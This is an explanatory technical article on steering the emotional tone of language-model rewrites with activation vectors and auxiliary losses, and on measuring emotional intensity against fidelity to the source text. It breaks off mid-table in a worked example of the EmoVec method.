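# Steering the emotional tone of language model rewrites: auxiliary losses and the trade-off between emotional intensity and fidelity

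## What an emotional rewrite is and how a model can be steered towards one

An emotional rewrite is a new version of a text that expresses a chosen emotion but should otherwise say the same thing. Anyone can ask a language model for one. Researchers can also steer the model, which means changing its internal activity while it writes, or train it with extra penalties for missing the emotion and for losing the meaning. It is difficult to express enough of the emotion without changing the message.

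Take a customer's message about a late delivery, with three invented rewrites:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Source | My order was due on 3 March and has not arrived. Please refund the £12 delivery fee. |
| Mildly angry | My order was due on 3 March and still has not arrived, which is annoying. Please refund the £12 delivery fee. |
| Very angry | My order was due on 3 March and it STILL has not arrived! This is unacceptable. Refund the £12 delivery fee now. |
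| Too angry | I have waited for weeks and had nothing but lies from you people! I want all my money back! |

Emotional intensity is how strongly the text expresses the target emotion, as judged by readers or an automatic scorer. It rises with each row. The reader's own reaction doesn't count, so a support agent may read the last message calmly and still rate it as furious.

Fidelity is how well the rewrite keeps the source's facts, claims and purpose, and does the task that was set. The mildly angry and very angry versions keep the date, the sum and the request. The last one drops the date and the £12, demands the whole price instead of the fee, and accuses the company of lying, which the source never did. Even the very angry version's fidelity is debatable, because it turns a polite request into an order, which a customer who wants to stay on good terms with the shop would count as a loss.

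A rewrite can also aim to reduce emotion. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) describes a system that tones down sensational text and is instructed to keep all facts, names and numbers. One of its two modes also appends a sentence of background. This may be useful, but it adds content, so it goes beyond a rewrite in the sense used here.

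### When the emotion is part of the message

The delivery message is an easy case because it states no feeling. When a text does state one, it can conflict with the target emotion. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) includes a tweet whose writer waited in a long line and "didnt feel impatient" about the delay. The paper's model, steered towards anger, produced a version whose writer is "still trying to contain my frustration". The rewrite keeps the line and the delay but reverses what the writer reported feeling, as any angry version would have to.

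In another of their examples, the model rewrote a French sentence meaning "I knew I was taking risks" to express fear by changing a single word. The result means "I fear I was taking risks", so the writer now only suspects what they knew in the original.

*Challenges in Emotion Style Transfer* (Helbig, Troiano and Klinger, 2020) proposed emotional rewriting as a task under the name "emotion style transfer" and placed emotions on the border between content and style. Helbig, Troiano and Klinger built a system that replaced individual words, and their project page, *Lexical Substitution-based Emotion Style Transfer*, reports that adjusting content and adjusting emotion were conflicting objectives. The conflict was strongest where a text implies an emotion through a judgement of the situation or a bodily reaction. For example, "My hands were shaking" contains no emotion word to replace, so removing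 the fear means changing what happened.

*From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), a survey of style transfer, defines success as the same message with a new emotional nuance, and leaves open whether that is always possible. In one of its examples, "I was going to knock down a pedestrian with my car" expresses fear, and in the joyful version the writer *wanted* to do it. The survey also reports a looser standard from work on sentiment, under which a rewrite need only keep the text's purpose, such as making a criticism. That standard is too loose for the delivery message, because the last version would meet it by still complaining and asking for money.

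A workable rule is that a rewriter may add an attitude where the source has none, but may not contradict one that the source states. Under this rule, some source texts can't be rewritten well with some target emotions, so a method should be marked down for a strongly angry rewrite of the impatience tweet, but not for a weakly angry one.

### What steering changes inside the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which updates it using the preceding tokens. The list at a given layer is called the token's hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that appears repeatedly in this research, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then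 converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

A hidden state is also a point in a space, here one with 4,096 dimensions, and from any point one can move in some direction. Researchers look for directions that separate, say, angry texts from neutral ones. An emotion vector is such a direction, usually a difference between averages. Steering adds it to the hidden state during generation:

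$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the original hidden state, $v$ is the emotion vector and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Steering does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

For example, suppose the model has written "This delay is" and gives "regrettable" a probability of 40%, "unacceptable" 10%, and all other words together 50%. The vector raises only the score of "unacceptable", by 2. Probabilities depend exponentially on scores, so the weight of "unacceptable" grows by a factor of e², about 7.4. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 100%, "unacceptable" has a probability of 45% and "regrettable" 24%.

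When the model reaches the date, it has written "due on" and gives "3" a probability of 95% and some angry word 0.1%. The same push of 2 raises the angry word to less than 1%, so the date remains far more likely. A push of 7 multiplies the angry word's weight by about 1,100, enough to overtake the date. A real vector moves thousands of scores at once, but the arithmetic suggests how a moderate push can change the tone where many wordings are plausible but preserve facts the model is confident about, and why a large push may not preserve them. Each chosen word also becomes part of the context, so one angry word makes another more likely.

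This picture fits best when the vector is added at the final layer, as in *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (Yong, Chang and colleagues, 2026). *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026) adds vectors at every layer. Later layers then transform the vectors added at earlier ones, which makes the effect on any single word harder to trace.

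Comparing directions requires a measure, and the usual one is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96. Cosine distance is 1 minus this value.

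Studies use cosine similarity to check whether meaning is preserved, but not all of them compare the same things. Yong and colleagues use a separate encoder to convert two finished texts into vectors. Reichman and colleagues compare the model's hidden states before and after steering. Both measures are called semantic similarity, but a good score on one does not guarantee a good score on the other.

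### Main and auxiliary losses

Adding a ready-made vector requires no further training. Other methods require training with a loss, a number that is high when the output is bad and that training is meant to lower. For ordinary language modelling, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct next token. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.30.

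An auxiliary loss is a further penalty added to this main one. For emotional rewriting there are typically two, one for missing the emotion and one for losing the meaning:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{main}} + w_e L_{\text{emotion}} + w_m L_{\text{meaning}}$$

The weights $w_e$ and $w_m$ settle how much of one a method will give up for the other. Suppose the three angry delivery messages are equally good as language, so that the main loss drops out of the comparison. Fix $w_e$ at 1 and assign some invented penalties:

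| Rewrite | Emotion loss | Meaning loss | Total, $w_m$ = 1 | Total, $w_m$ = 2 | Total, $w_m$ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly angry | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.70 | **0.85** |
| Very angry | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 | **0.60** | 1.05 |
| Too angry | 0.05 | 0.35 | **0.40** | 0.75 | 1.80 |

With equal weights, the message that lost the date has the lowest total loss, so it ranks first. Doubling the weight on meaning puts the very angry version first, and a weight of 5 puts the mild one first. Adjusting the weight doesn't help if the meaning loss fails to detect a changed fact. For example, a penalty based on vector similarity may barely increase when 3 March becomes 8 March.

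### Categories and scales of emotion

Asking for an "angrier" text requires some way of describing emotions, and this research uses two. The first is a list of categories, most commonly the psychologist Paul Ekman's six basic emotions: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Categories are easy to use in instructions and as labels, but they overlap, so a method that aims at one emotion can also produce a good deal of a related one. When Diallo and colleagues steered texts towards anger at a strength of 0.25, readers rated the anger at 2.95 on a scale from 0 to 7, and the disgust at 2.57.

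The alternative places each emotion on three scales: valence (how pleasant it is), arousal (how activated) and dominance (how much in control). Anger and fear are both unpleasant and highly activated. They differ mainly in dominance, since an angry person tends to feel more in control than a frightened one. The scales also describe the change from the mild delivery message to the very angry one, which raises the arousal but keeps the category the same. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) steers hidden states along these three scales, but it measures how well the model then performs tasks, not how it rewrites a text.

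With either description, intensity still has to be measured. The label "anger" doesn't specify how much anger, and readers or a scorer must still confirm that the text conveys the intended position on the three scales.

### Perceived, expressed and rewritten emotion

Studies of emotion steering measure three different outcomes, often under the same name.

The main steering results of Reichman and colleagues concern perceived emotion, which is the label a model gives to a text it receives. Their method raised the share of English texts that Llama 3.1 8B labelled with the target emotion from 9% to 83%, without changing the texts. The tweet about the long line comes from a set of sample rewrites that accompanies these results, but the set is too small to show how often a rewrite keeps the original's facts.

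Success at reading emotion also doesn't automatically carry over to writing it. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's hidden states. An accurate probe shows that the hidden states contain information about emotion, but it takes an experiment to find out whether pushing them along the probe's direction changes the emotion of the generated text.

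Expressed emotion is the emotion in a response that the model composes freely. Diallo and colleagues used 19 prompts, including one for a description of a typical day in the life of a 1980s family. Without steering, the model described a father with an office job and a family that ate spaghetti and watched television. When steered towards anger, it described a mother who could not afford a washing machine and children in hand-me-downs. With joy, the family spent the afternoon in the park, and with sadness, the father worked long factory hours for little pay. All of these are acceptable answers because the prompt did not specify a particular family, but the steered versions would fail as rewrites of the unsteered text because they change its details.

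Yong and colleagues come closer to testing fidelity, because they compare each steered response with an unsteered response to the same scenario and find that the two differ more as the steering gets stronger. But they didn't instruct the steered model to preserve the unsteered answer, so some of the difference may reflect another legitimate reply.

Rewritten emotion is the emotion in a new version of a fixed source text. Only this outcome tests the whole task, because only a rewrite has a source to be faithful to. In *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News*, Guo, He and colleagues (2026) produced many such rewrites by telling GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rewrite news articles in a named emotion, without any steering. They assumed that the facts had survived and checked a subset by hand, finding the major claims "generally preserved". On one set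 of 90 mostly political articles, their fake-news detector was right 90.6% of the time on the originals and 77.1% on the joyful versions. The new tone may account for that drop, but altered facts could also have contributed, and a partial check cannot rule them out.

A language model changes the emotion of a text even when asked only to revise it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) counts emotion words in essays before and after revision. Language models increased positive words by 37 to 54% and negative words by 24 to 38%, while human revisers changed both only a little. If a steered rewrite is angrier than its source, part of the increase may therefore come from the rewriting alone. To measure the effect of steering, one has to compare the steered rewrite with an ordinary rewrite of the same text by the same model, as well as with the source.

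## Measuring the emotion and checking what the rewrite kept

A steered rewrite needs two scores, one for emotional intensity and one for fidelity. Automatic emotion scores are reliable enough for comparing averages over many texts, but less reliable for any single text. Fidelity is harder to score because the usual measure, embedding similarity, often ranks a rewrite with a wrong fact above a faithful one.

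### Scoring the emotion

The scorer that takes the least compute is a classifier, a small model trained on texts with emotion labels. It returns a probability for each label. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) counts a steered text as a success when the target emotion's probability exceeds 0.5.

However, a classifier's probability does not measure how intense an emotion is. If the classifier already gives the mildly angry delivery message a 98% probability of anger, it can score the very angry one only slightly higher. The probabilities also sum to 1, so raising one emotion's probability lowers the total for the others, even if a reader would find several emotions in the text.

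A language model can instead rate a text on a scale. The scale in the rating prompt of *Lost Before Translation* (2026) runs from 1 for a purely factual text to 7 for overwhelming emotion. The model must also give the lowest and highest intensity within the text, which helps when a rewrite puts one furious sentence among calm ones. But the description of level 7 mentions capital letters and exclamation marks, so a rewrite might score higher just by adding them.

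*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared how four small language models and human annotators rated emotion in text. The models matched people best on emotions with their own vocabulary, such as gratitude and love, and worst on those that depend on context, such as approval. Three of the four used the annoyance and disapproval labels too often and the neutral label too rarely, so they could rate an ordinary complaint as angrier than people would. On a separate set of sentences, the models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.49 to 0.67 for valence but only 0.19 to 0.34 for arousal. The weak correlation for arousal is a problem for measuring intensity, because a mild complaint and a furious one differ mainly in arousal.

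*Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) reports better results. GPT-4o's ratings of a standard set of images correlated with average human ratings at 0.89 for valence and 0.81 for arousal. But telling a pleasant image from a disturbing one is probably easier than ranking two versions of the same complaint.

Agreement among several language models is weak evidence that their emotion labels match human judgment. *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026) compared the emotion labels that three people and three language models gave to narrative passages. The models were unanimous on 85.2% of the labels and the people on 62.6%, but the two groups' majority votes matched only 58.1% of the time. Where all three models agreed, the match with people rose to 65.8%.

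### How far people and a classifier agree

Diallo and colleagues ran the largest human test of emotion steering covered here. They steered a variant of Llama 3 8B towards six emotions at eight strengths, from 0 to 0.35, on each of 19 prompts. Each of 190 native English speakers rated the 48 resulting texts for one prompt, so every text had ten readers. They scored each text from 0 to 7 for comprehensibility and for each of the six emotions, and were asked to rate the emotion in the text, not their own. The paper reports over 7,000 ratings in total, which fits 190 people each reading 42 steered texts, leaving out the six at strength 0.

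The remaining six texts were copies of the same unsteered answer, which provides a check on noise. Their average anger ratings ranged from 0.91 to 1.08, so averages over all participants are stable to within about 0.2 points.

A classifier with a reported accuracy of 66% scored the same texts. The table gives its correlation with the human ratings and two measures of how well the readers agreed.

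| Target emotion | Correlation, people and classifier | Reliability of one reader | Reliability of ten readers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.985 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| Fear | 0.973 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Sadness | 0.971 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Joy | 0.813 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Anger | 0.758 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Surprise | 0.157 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

The correlations average 0.776. The value for surprise is low, but steering barely changed the surprise in the texts by either measure, which left little variation to correlate. The low value therefore doesn't show that the classifier is bad at detecting surprise.

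Reliability here is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between texts, as opposed to differences between readers. One reader's score for one text is therefore mostly noise. A standard formula predicts the reliability of an average over $k$ readers from that of a single reader, $r$:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

For anger, with $r$ = 0.33, averaging three readers' ratings gives a reliability of 0.60. Averaging ten gives 0.83, close to the 0.79 that Diallo and colleagues report. Their abstract gives a range of 0.71 to 0.87, which applies to averages of ten readers and excludes surprise.

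The correlations look stronger than they are because each is calculated from only eight points, one average per steering strength. Averages can agree even when individual scores don't. Suppose people rate two weakly steered texts 1 and 3 and two strongly steered texts 3 and 5, while a classifier using the same scale rates the weak pair 3 and 1 and the strong pair 5 and 3. Both sets of averages rise from 2 to 4 and correlate perfectly, but the people and the classifier disagree at each strength about which text is more emotional. Having only eight points also makes the estimates imprecise. A conventional 95% interval around anger's correlation of 0.758 runs from about 0.11 to 0.95.

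*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared people's ratings of traits such as deference and guardedness with those of language-model judges. The correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.60 on single responses and rose substantially when the researchers averaged the ratings over all of each model's responses. A high correlation between averages therefore supports using a classifier to compare steering strengths, but not to pick the best of five rewrites.

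A correlation can also hide a wrong label. When Diallo and colleagues steered towards anger, the classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5. In people's ratings, anger rose by 2.0 points between no steering and a strength of 0.25, but disgust also rose by 1.9 and sadness by 0.7, increases that a test recording only the target emotion would miss.

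The abstract describes the average of 0.776 as agreement on "quality ratings", but the figure comes from the emotion scores. The study measured quality as comprehensibility. Human and automatic comprehensibility ratings began to fall at about the same strength, but the automatic ratings came from the language model that had generated the texts, and that model may overrate text in its own style.

A comprehensible text can also be unfaithful to its source, so the clarity of the angry account of the 1980s family that can't afford a washing machine doesn't establish its fidelity. Diallo and colleagues did not measure content preservation, although one of their prompts asked for a summary of *The Lord of the Rings*, which they could have checked against the plot.

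### Why embedding similarity misses changed facts

Most automatic fidelity metrics encode the whole original and the whole rewrite as vectors, called sentence embeddings, and take the cosine similarity of the two. This score is quick to compute and works well for finding texts on the same topic.

Encoder similarity works badly for finding changed facts. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) tested an encoder on 8,327 source passages, each with two variants. One was a restyled version that a language model wrote under instructions to keep every fact. The other was a near-copy with a single error, such as a beryllium surface instead of a magnesium one. The average similarity to the source was 0.83 for the faithful version and 0.99 for the false one, and the encoder ranked the false one higher in 99.58% of cases.

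The test is harsh because the faithful versions were on average five times as long as their sources. The gap was smaller among the quarter of faithful versions that had lengthened least, but the false versions still scored higher on average. Emotional rewrites are usually closer to their sources in length, so the gap would probably be even smaller for them.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited a working safety check meant to block any rewrite that altered an instruction. The check blocked rewrites that scored below 0.60 for similarity to the original. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it blocked none of them because all scored at least 0.83. "Withhold the study drug" and "Administer the study drug" scored 0.96. A different cutoff would hardly have helped, since even one tuned on the test data reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.57, where guessing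 gives 0.50. The check did worst on changed quantities and on "must" weakened to "should", which are easy changes to make when softening or sharpening a message.

These failures occur because the similarity score responds strongly to wording, and a false fact may change only one word while a faithful restatement can change nearly all of them. A single word affects the score even less in a long sentence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a long sentence saying that research grants "may" be available with a version that says "may very well". Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of the two sentences raised it to 0.98.

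Embeddings can still contain some information about negation. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best of nine encoder set-ups separated them fairly well, though the test had only ten pairs of each kind. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) found that eight of nine encoders scored the negation of a sentence about polar bear DNA as closer to it than a paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. Over a larger set, however, the encoders placed very close paraphrases nearer than negations 77% of the time. This fell to about half for pairs that people rated only roughly equivalent. A strongly emotional rewrite and its original are more like these looser pairs.

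*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) likewise reports that only some encoders distinguish a negation from a harmless insertion. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) improved an encoder's results on negation by training it on examples of negation and hedging. After retraining, Adeola's encoder ranked the faithful version first in 29% of cases, up from 0.4%, but it still got most cases wrong.

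A similarity score far above that of random pairs of texts can establish that a rewrite is about the same story as its original, but not that the names, dates and events are still right. Researchers nonetheless use similarity as proof that content survived. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) studies language-model rewrites of personal stories. Their average similarity to the originals was 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs, and the paper treats this as confirmation that the rewrites changed form and not content.

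### What hidden-state similarity measures

Reichman and colleagues compare the model's final-layer hidden states with and without steering, using a loss that combines cosine distance with a scaled straight-line distance. For Llama 3.1 8B on English texts, the loss averaged 0.22, ranging from 0.14 for sadness to 0.25 for fear.

Computing this score doesn't require a rewrite, so it can't show whether a rewrite kept a date. It also can't be used to rank models. OLMo 2, another open model, scored 0.06, but that may only reflect hidden states arranged differently from Llama's. Reichman and colleagues also trained their steering module to keep this same loss low, so a low value shows that the training worked but isn't independent evidence that the rewrites preserved meaning.

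### Entailment checks, fact lists and informed judges

An entailment check uses a model that decides whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The result depends on the direction of the test. In Adeola's example, "A person in an orange shirt reaching up" entails "A person is reaching ...", but the second doesn't entail the first because it doesn't mention the shirt. Testing whether the source follows from the rewrite checks for omissions, and testing whether the rewrite follows from the source checks for additions.

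The test for additions would flag anger that the user asked for, because "This is unacceptable" doesn't follow from the polite delivery message. Testing only factual claims, one at a time, partly avoids this. Entailment models can also be unreliable. The one that Frias tried scored 0.83 at separating altered from faithful instructions on one set, where chance is 0.50, but only 0.53 on a set written separately.

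A fact list is a more direct check. Before the rewrite, someone lists the details it must keep. For the delivery message, these are the due date of 3 March, the order's failure to arrive, and the request for a refund of the £12 delivery fee. A reader or a language model then marks each item as kept, changed or missing, and notes any new claims. The list should also include hedges, frequency words and rough quantities. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) built 80 test passages by editing one such expression in each, and every edit clearly changed what a sentence asserted. The method does not protect details that the list's writer did not think to include.

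Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, compared several of these approaches. They built 500 rewrites, with two versions of each source. One version had a large change of style and no error, while the other had a smaller change of style and a planted error, in which they swapped, dropped or invented information. For instance, in a positive version of "President of China lunches with Brazilian President", he "enjoys lunches with the Brazilian first lady". People then rated how well each version preserved the content. The table shows how closely some automatic measures matched those ratings, and how closely they had matched human ratings of rewrites from existing systems.

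| Measure | Existing systems' rewrites | Rewrites with planted errors | Planted errors, sentiment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (BLEU) | 0.57 | −0.17 | −0.82 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.62 | 0.01 | −0.50 |
| Generated questions and answers (QuestEval) | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B, told the target style | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

On the older rewrites, embedding similarity appears to measure fidelity almost as well as the language model does. Pauli and colleagues suspect this is because the successful rewrites in those sets happened to stay close to their sources. When faithful rewrites could also differ greatly from their sources, embedding similarity became useless as a measure. On changes of sentiment, the closest task in the test to changing emotion, it gave higher scores to the versions with errors.

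Their test set is deliberately hard for similarity scores, and a typical collection of rewrites would fall somewhere between the two cases. But a method that increases emotional intensity moves its rewrites towards the harder case. Giving the language model the target style presumably helps because it can then treat an angry phrase as intended and a new date as an error. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025), which covered sentiment changes and the removal of toxic language, also found that language models and combinations of measures can match human ratings better.

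### Three published rewrites, claim by claim

Reichman and colleagues print three rewrites from their trained steering module, all short enough to check by hand. Two are the angry tweet and the French sentence described earlier.

| Target emotion | Kept | Changed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | The long wait, the delayed business, and listening to "the master" about the reasons and how to help | "i didnt feel impatient" becomes "still trying to contain my frustration" | A verdict that "it's just not good enough" |
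| Happiness | The writer has not googled the story, thought it was cool and is a "WW2 buff" | "Is that seriously the story?" becomes a question about "the most amazing story" | "yet", which hints that the writer means to look it up |
| Fear (French) | The writer was taking risks | "Je savais" (I knew) becomes "Je crains" (I fear) | Nothing |

The angry rewrite would pass a check against a list of facts that covers only events. The check can catch the reversal only if the list includes the feeling the writer reported. Reversing that feeling also changes the point of the text, because a story about staying patient becomes a complaint.

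The error in the happy version is easier to overlook. The original question seems to express surprise or doubt that this is really the story. The rewrite loses that doubt and asks instead whether the story is the most amazing one. No name, number or event has changed, so a check on those alone would miss the error.

The French rewrite is ungrammatical and less certain than its source. "Je crains que" requires the subjunctive, and since both verbs have the same subject, a natural version would be "Je crains d'avoir pris des risques".

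All three rewrites therefore change something the source said. Embedding similarity is least likely to detect such changes when a rewrite reuses most of the source's wording, as all three do.

### A minimum set of checks

A modest evaluation of steered rewrites could consist of the following:

1. List the source's facts, requests, hedges and stated feelings before generating anything. Afterwards, mark each as kept, changed or missing, and record new factual claims. A language model that knows the target emotion can do the first pass, but a person should check everything it flags and a sample of what it approves.
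2. Score the neighbouring emotions as well as the target, on separate scales. For anger this means at least disgust and sadness.
3. Have about ten people rate a subset of the rewrites, and report how well the automatic scores match theirs text by text, not only on average.
4. Generate several unsteered rewrites of each source, and put them through the same checks.

The last of these provides a baseline. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. Yong and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, at which two unsteered answers to the same prompt will normally differ. A similarity of 0.86 between a steered and an unsteered rewrite is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how similar two unsteered rewrites are.

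*Route-Induced Density and Stability (RIDE)* (2026), a study of how prompts affect a model's internal states, uses a suitable formula. One generates $K$ outputs from the same prompt, converts each into an embedding $e$, and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{k<l} \cos(e_k, e_l)$$

Suppose five unsteered rewrites have an average similarity of 0.90 across their ten pairs, and steered rewrites have an average similarity of 0.86 to the unsteered ones. Steering then accounts for a drop of 0.04, not the full 0.14 between 0.86 and a perfect similarity of 1. This comparison requires a temperature above zero. At zero, the unsteered rewrites are normally identical, so their similarity is 1, and a small amount of steering that changes one early word can change the rest of the text.

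The embedding baseline can miss changed facts because embeddings do, so the fact list needs its own baseline from unsteered rewrites. If 2 of 20 unsteered rewrites lose the delivery date and 3 of 20 steered ones do, most of the losses come from the model's ordinary rewriting, and a difference of one is too small to attribute to steering.

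## Building an emotion vector and adding it during generation

Building an emotion vector and steering with it takes five steps:

1. Collect texts that express the target emotion, and comparison texts that are neutral or express other emotions.
2. Run every text through the model, record the hidden states at each layer, and average them over the text's tokens. Each text then yields one vector per layer.
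3. Average these vectors over the emotional texts and over the comparison texts, and subtract the comparison average from the emotional one.
4. Choose the layer or layers at which to intervene.
5. During generation, multiply the vector by the steering strength and add it to the hidden state of each new token at those layers.

Methods differ mainly in which texts they compare, what they strip out of the difference, and where in the model they add it.

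Diallo and colleagues trace the idea to work from 2022, in which researchers had to optimise a separate vector for every sentence they wanted the model to produce. In 2023 Alexander Turner and colleagues replaced this step by subtracting the hidden states for one prompt from those for its opposite, such as "love" and "hate", a method that became known as activation addition. In 2024 Kai Konen and colleagues averaged over collections of labelled texts and called the results style vectors. The same year Nina Rimsky and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition, which averages the differences over many pairs of positive and negative examples. They used it to control behaviours such as factuality and sycophancy rather than emotion.

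### Style vectors, with a worked example

Diallo and colleagues, who include several of the inventors of style vectors, compute one vector per layer. For layer $i$, let $\bar a^{(i)}(t)$ be the average hidden state over texts in the target style $t$, and $\bar a^{(i)}(c_j)$ the average over texts in one of $s$ contrasting styles. The style vector is

$$v^{(i)}(t) = \bar a^{(i)}(t) - \frac{1}{s}\sum_{j=1}^{s} \bar a^{(i)}(c_j)$$

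Steering then adds $\lambda\, v^{(i)}(t)$ to the hidden state at layer $i$, with the same steering strength $\lambda$ at every layer.

With three coordinates instead of 4,096, the calculation fits in a table. Real coordinates rarely have such tidy meanings, but suppose they record how pleasant, how activated and how political a text is:

| Average over | Pleasant | Activated | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
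| Angry texts (target) | −2 | 3 | 4 |
| Joyful texts | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sad texts | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| Neutral texts | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| The three contrasting groups | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Anger vector** (target minus contrast) | **−2** | **3** | **3** |

A strength of 0.5 adds half the vector, which changes a hidden state of (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1.5, 1.5). The text becomes less pleasant and more activated, as intended, but also more political, because the angry texts in this sample happened to be about politics.

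Diallo and colleagues took their texts from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments with emotion labels. They sorted 53,994 comments into the six basic emotions and a neutral category, with 19,440 for joy but only 881 for disgust and 814 for fear. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of texts, so fear's average is roughly five times as noisy as joy's. Yet readers noticed the steering most for disgust and fear, the two smallest groups, so several hundred texts appear to be enough. They hardly noticed it for surprise, which had 5,839 comments, so something other than sample size must explain that failure.

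The formula gives every contrasting group equal weight. Anger has six such groups, so disgust makes up only a sixth of what the formula subtracts. Most of what anger and disgust have in common stays in the vector, which may be one reason why steering towards anger raised disgust in the texts almost as much as it raised anger. *Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), which draws on 211,225 labelled texts, subtracts a neutral average instead, so its vectors keep everything the target shares with other emotions.

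### Keeping the topic out of the vector

People who post angry comments tend to write about different topics, and in a different register, from people who post joyful ones. The difference between the two averages therefore includes topic and register as well as emotion. In the table above, politics makes up as much of the anger vector as activation does.

Paired texts avoid much of the problem. The model answers the same question twice, once neutrally and once angrily, and subtracting the neutral answer's hidden state from the angry one's cancels out the topic. Suppose the neutral answer to a political question has the hidden state (0, −1, 4) and the angry answer has (−3, 1, 4). For a question about dinner, the two are (1, 0, −1) and (0, 4, −1). The differences are (−3, 2, 0) and (−1, 4, 0), and their average, (−2, 3, 0), has no political component. Dong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable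 Emotion Generation with Emotion Vectors*, build their vectors this way, averaging over tokens and then over pairs of neutral and emotional texts.

The question should not name the emotion either. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* uses input texts without emotion words, so that differences in hidden states come from the emotion the model expresses, not from the input.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, use the same topics for every emotion instead of pairing texts. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write twelve stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotions, about 205,000 in total. They start averaging at the 50th token because a story's opening words may not yet convey the emotion.

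Pairing cancels only what the two texts have in common. Yong and colleagues prompt for "factual, objective, and concise statements" in the neutral text, and for emotion words, descriptive phrases and figurative language in the emotional one. The two texts therefore also differ in vividness and probably in length. A vector built from them will push towards metaphor as well as anger, and a metaphor can add a claim that is not in the source.

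For rewriting, pairs of rewrites would work better. One could take a neutral and an angry version of the delivery message, check both against the same list of facts, and compute the difference between their activations. The two versions would then share their facts as well as their topic, while free answers to the same question may describe different events.

### EmoVec's filtering and cleaning

Yong and colleagues go beyond averaging and try to remove everything except emotion from the difference. Their method, EmoVec, starts with 80 short scenarios per emotion. In one meant to elicit anger, a partner has spent much of the couple's emergency savings without asking, and the model is asked how "you" feel. The model answers each scenario twice in the first person, once neutrally and once emotionally.

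A second language model then scores the emotional answer for the strength of the target emotion and the neutral answer for the absence of emotion. EmoVec keeps a pair only if both scores are high enough, which removes failed attempts such as an "angry" answer that is merely polite. But the scoring prompts do not include a check that the two answers describe the same events, so pairs with different content can still pass the filter.

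For each remaining pair $t$, the emotional shift is the hidden state for the emotional answer minus that for the neutral one:

$$\Delta_t = h_t^{\text{emotional}} - h_t^{\text{neutral}}$$

The simpler method would average these shifts and stop there. EmoVec, as the paper prints it, continues with three operations:

1. Centring: for each emotion, subtract the average shift $\bar\Delta$ from every individual shift, giving $\Delta'_t = \Delta_t - \bar\Delta$.
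2. Component removal: pool the centred shifts of all the emotions, find the directions along which they vary most, and delete those directions from every shift.
3. Aggregation: for each emotion, find the direction along which the remaining shifts vary most, scale it to length 1, and use it as the emotion vector.

The directions of greatest variation are called principal components. Deleting a component removes the part of a shift that lies along it. For example, if the component is the second axis, a shift of (3, 2) becomes (3, 0). Yong and colleagues expect the largest components to reflect differences between scenarios, such as topic or style, so deleting them should leave the emotion.

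### What the centring removes

The first operation, centring, is a problem because it subtracts the average shift $\bar\Delta$, which is the simpler method's emotion vector. This leaves only each scenario's deviation from the average, which the paper describes as noise from the scenarios.

Suppose four angry answers produce the following shifts, where the coordinates stand for anger, topic and sentence length:

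| Scenario | Shift | After centring | After removing the largest component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3, 1) | (0, 3, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| B | (4, −3, 1) | (0, −3, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
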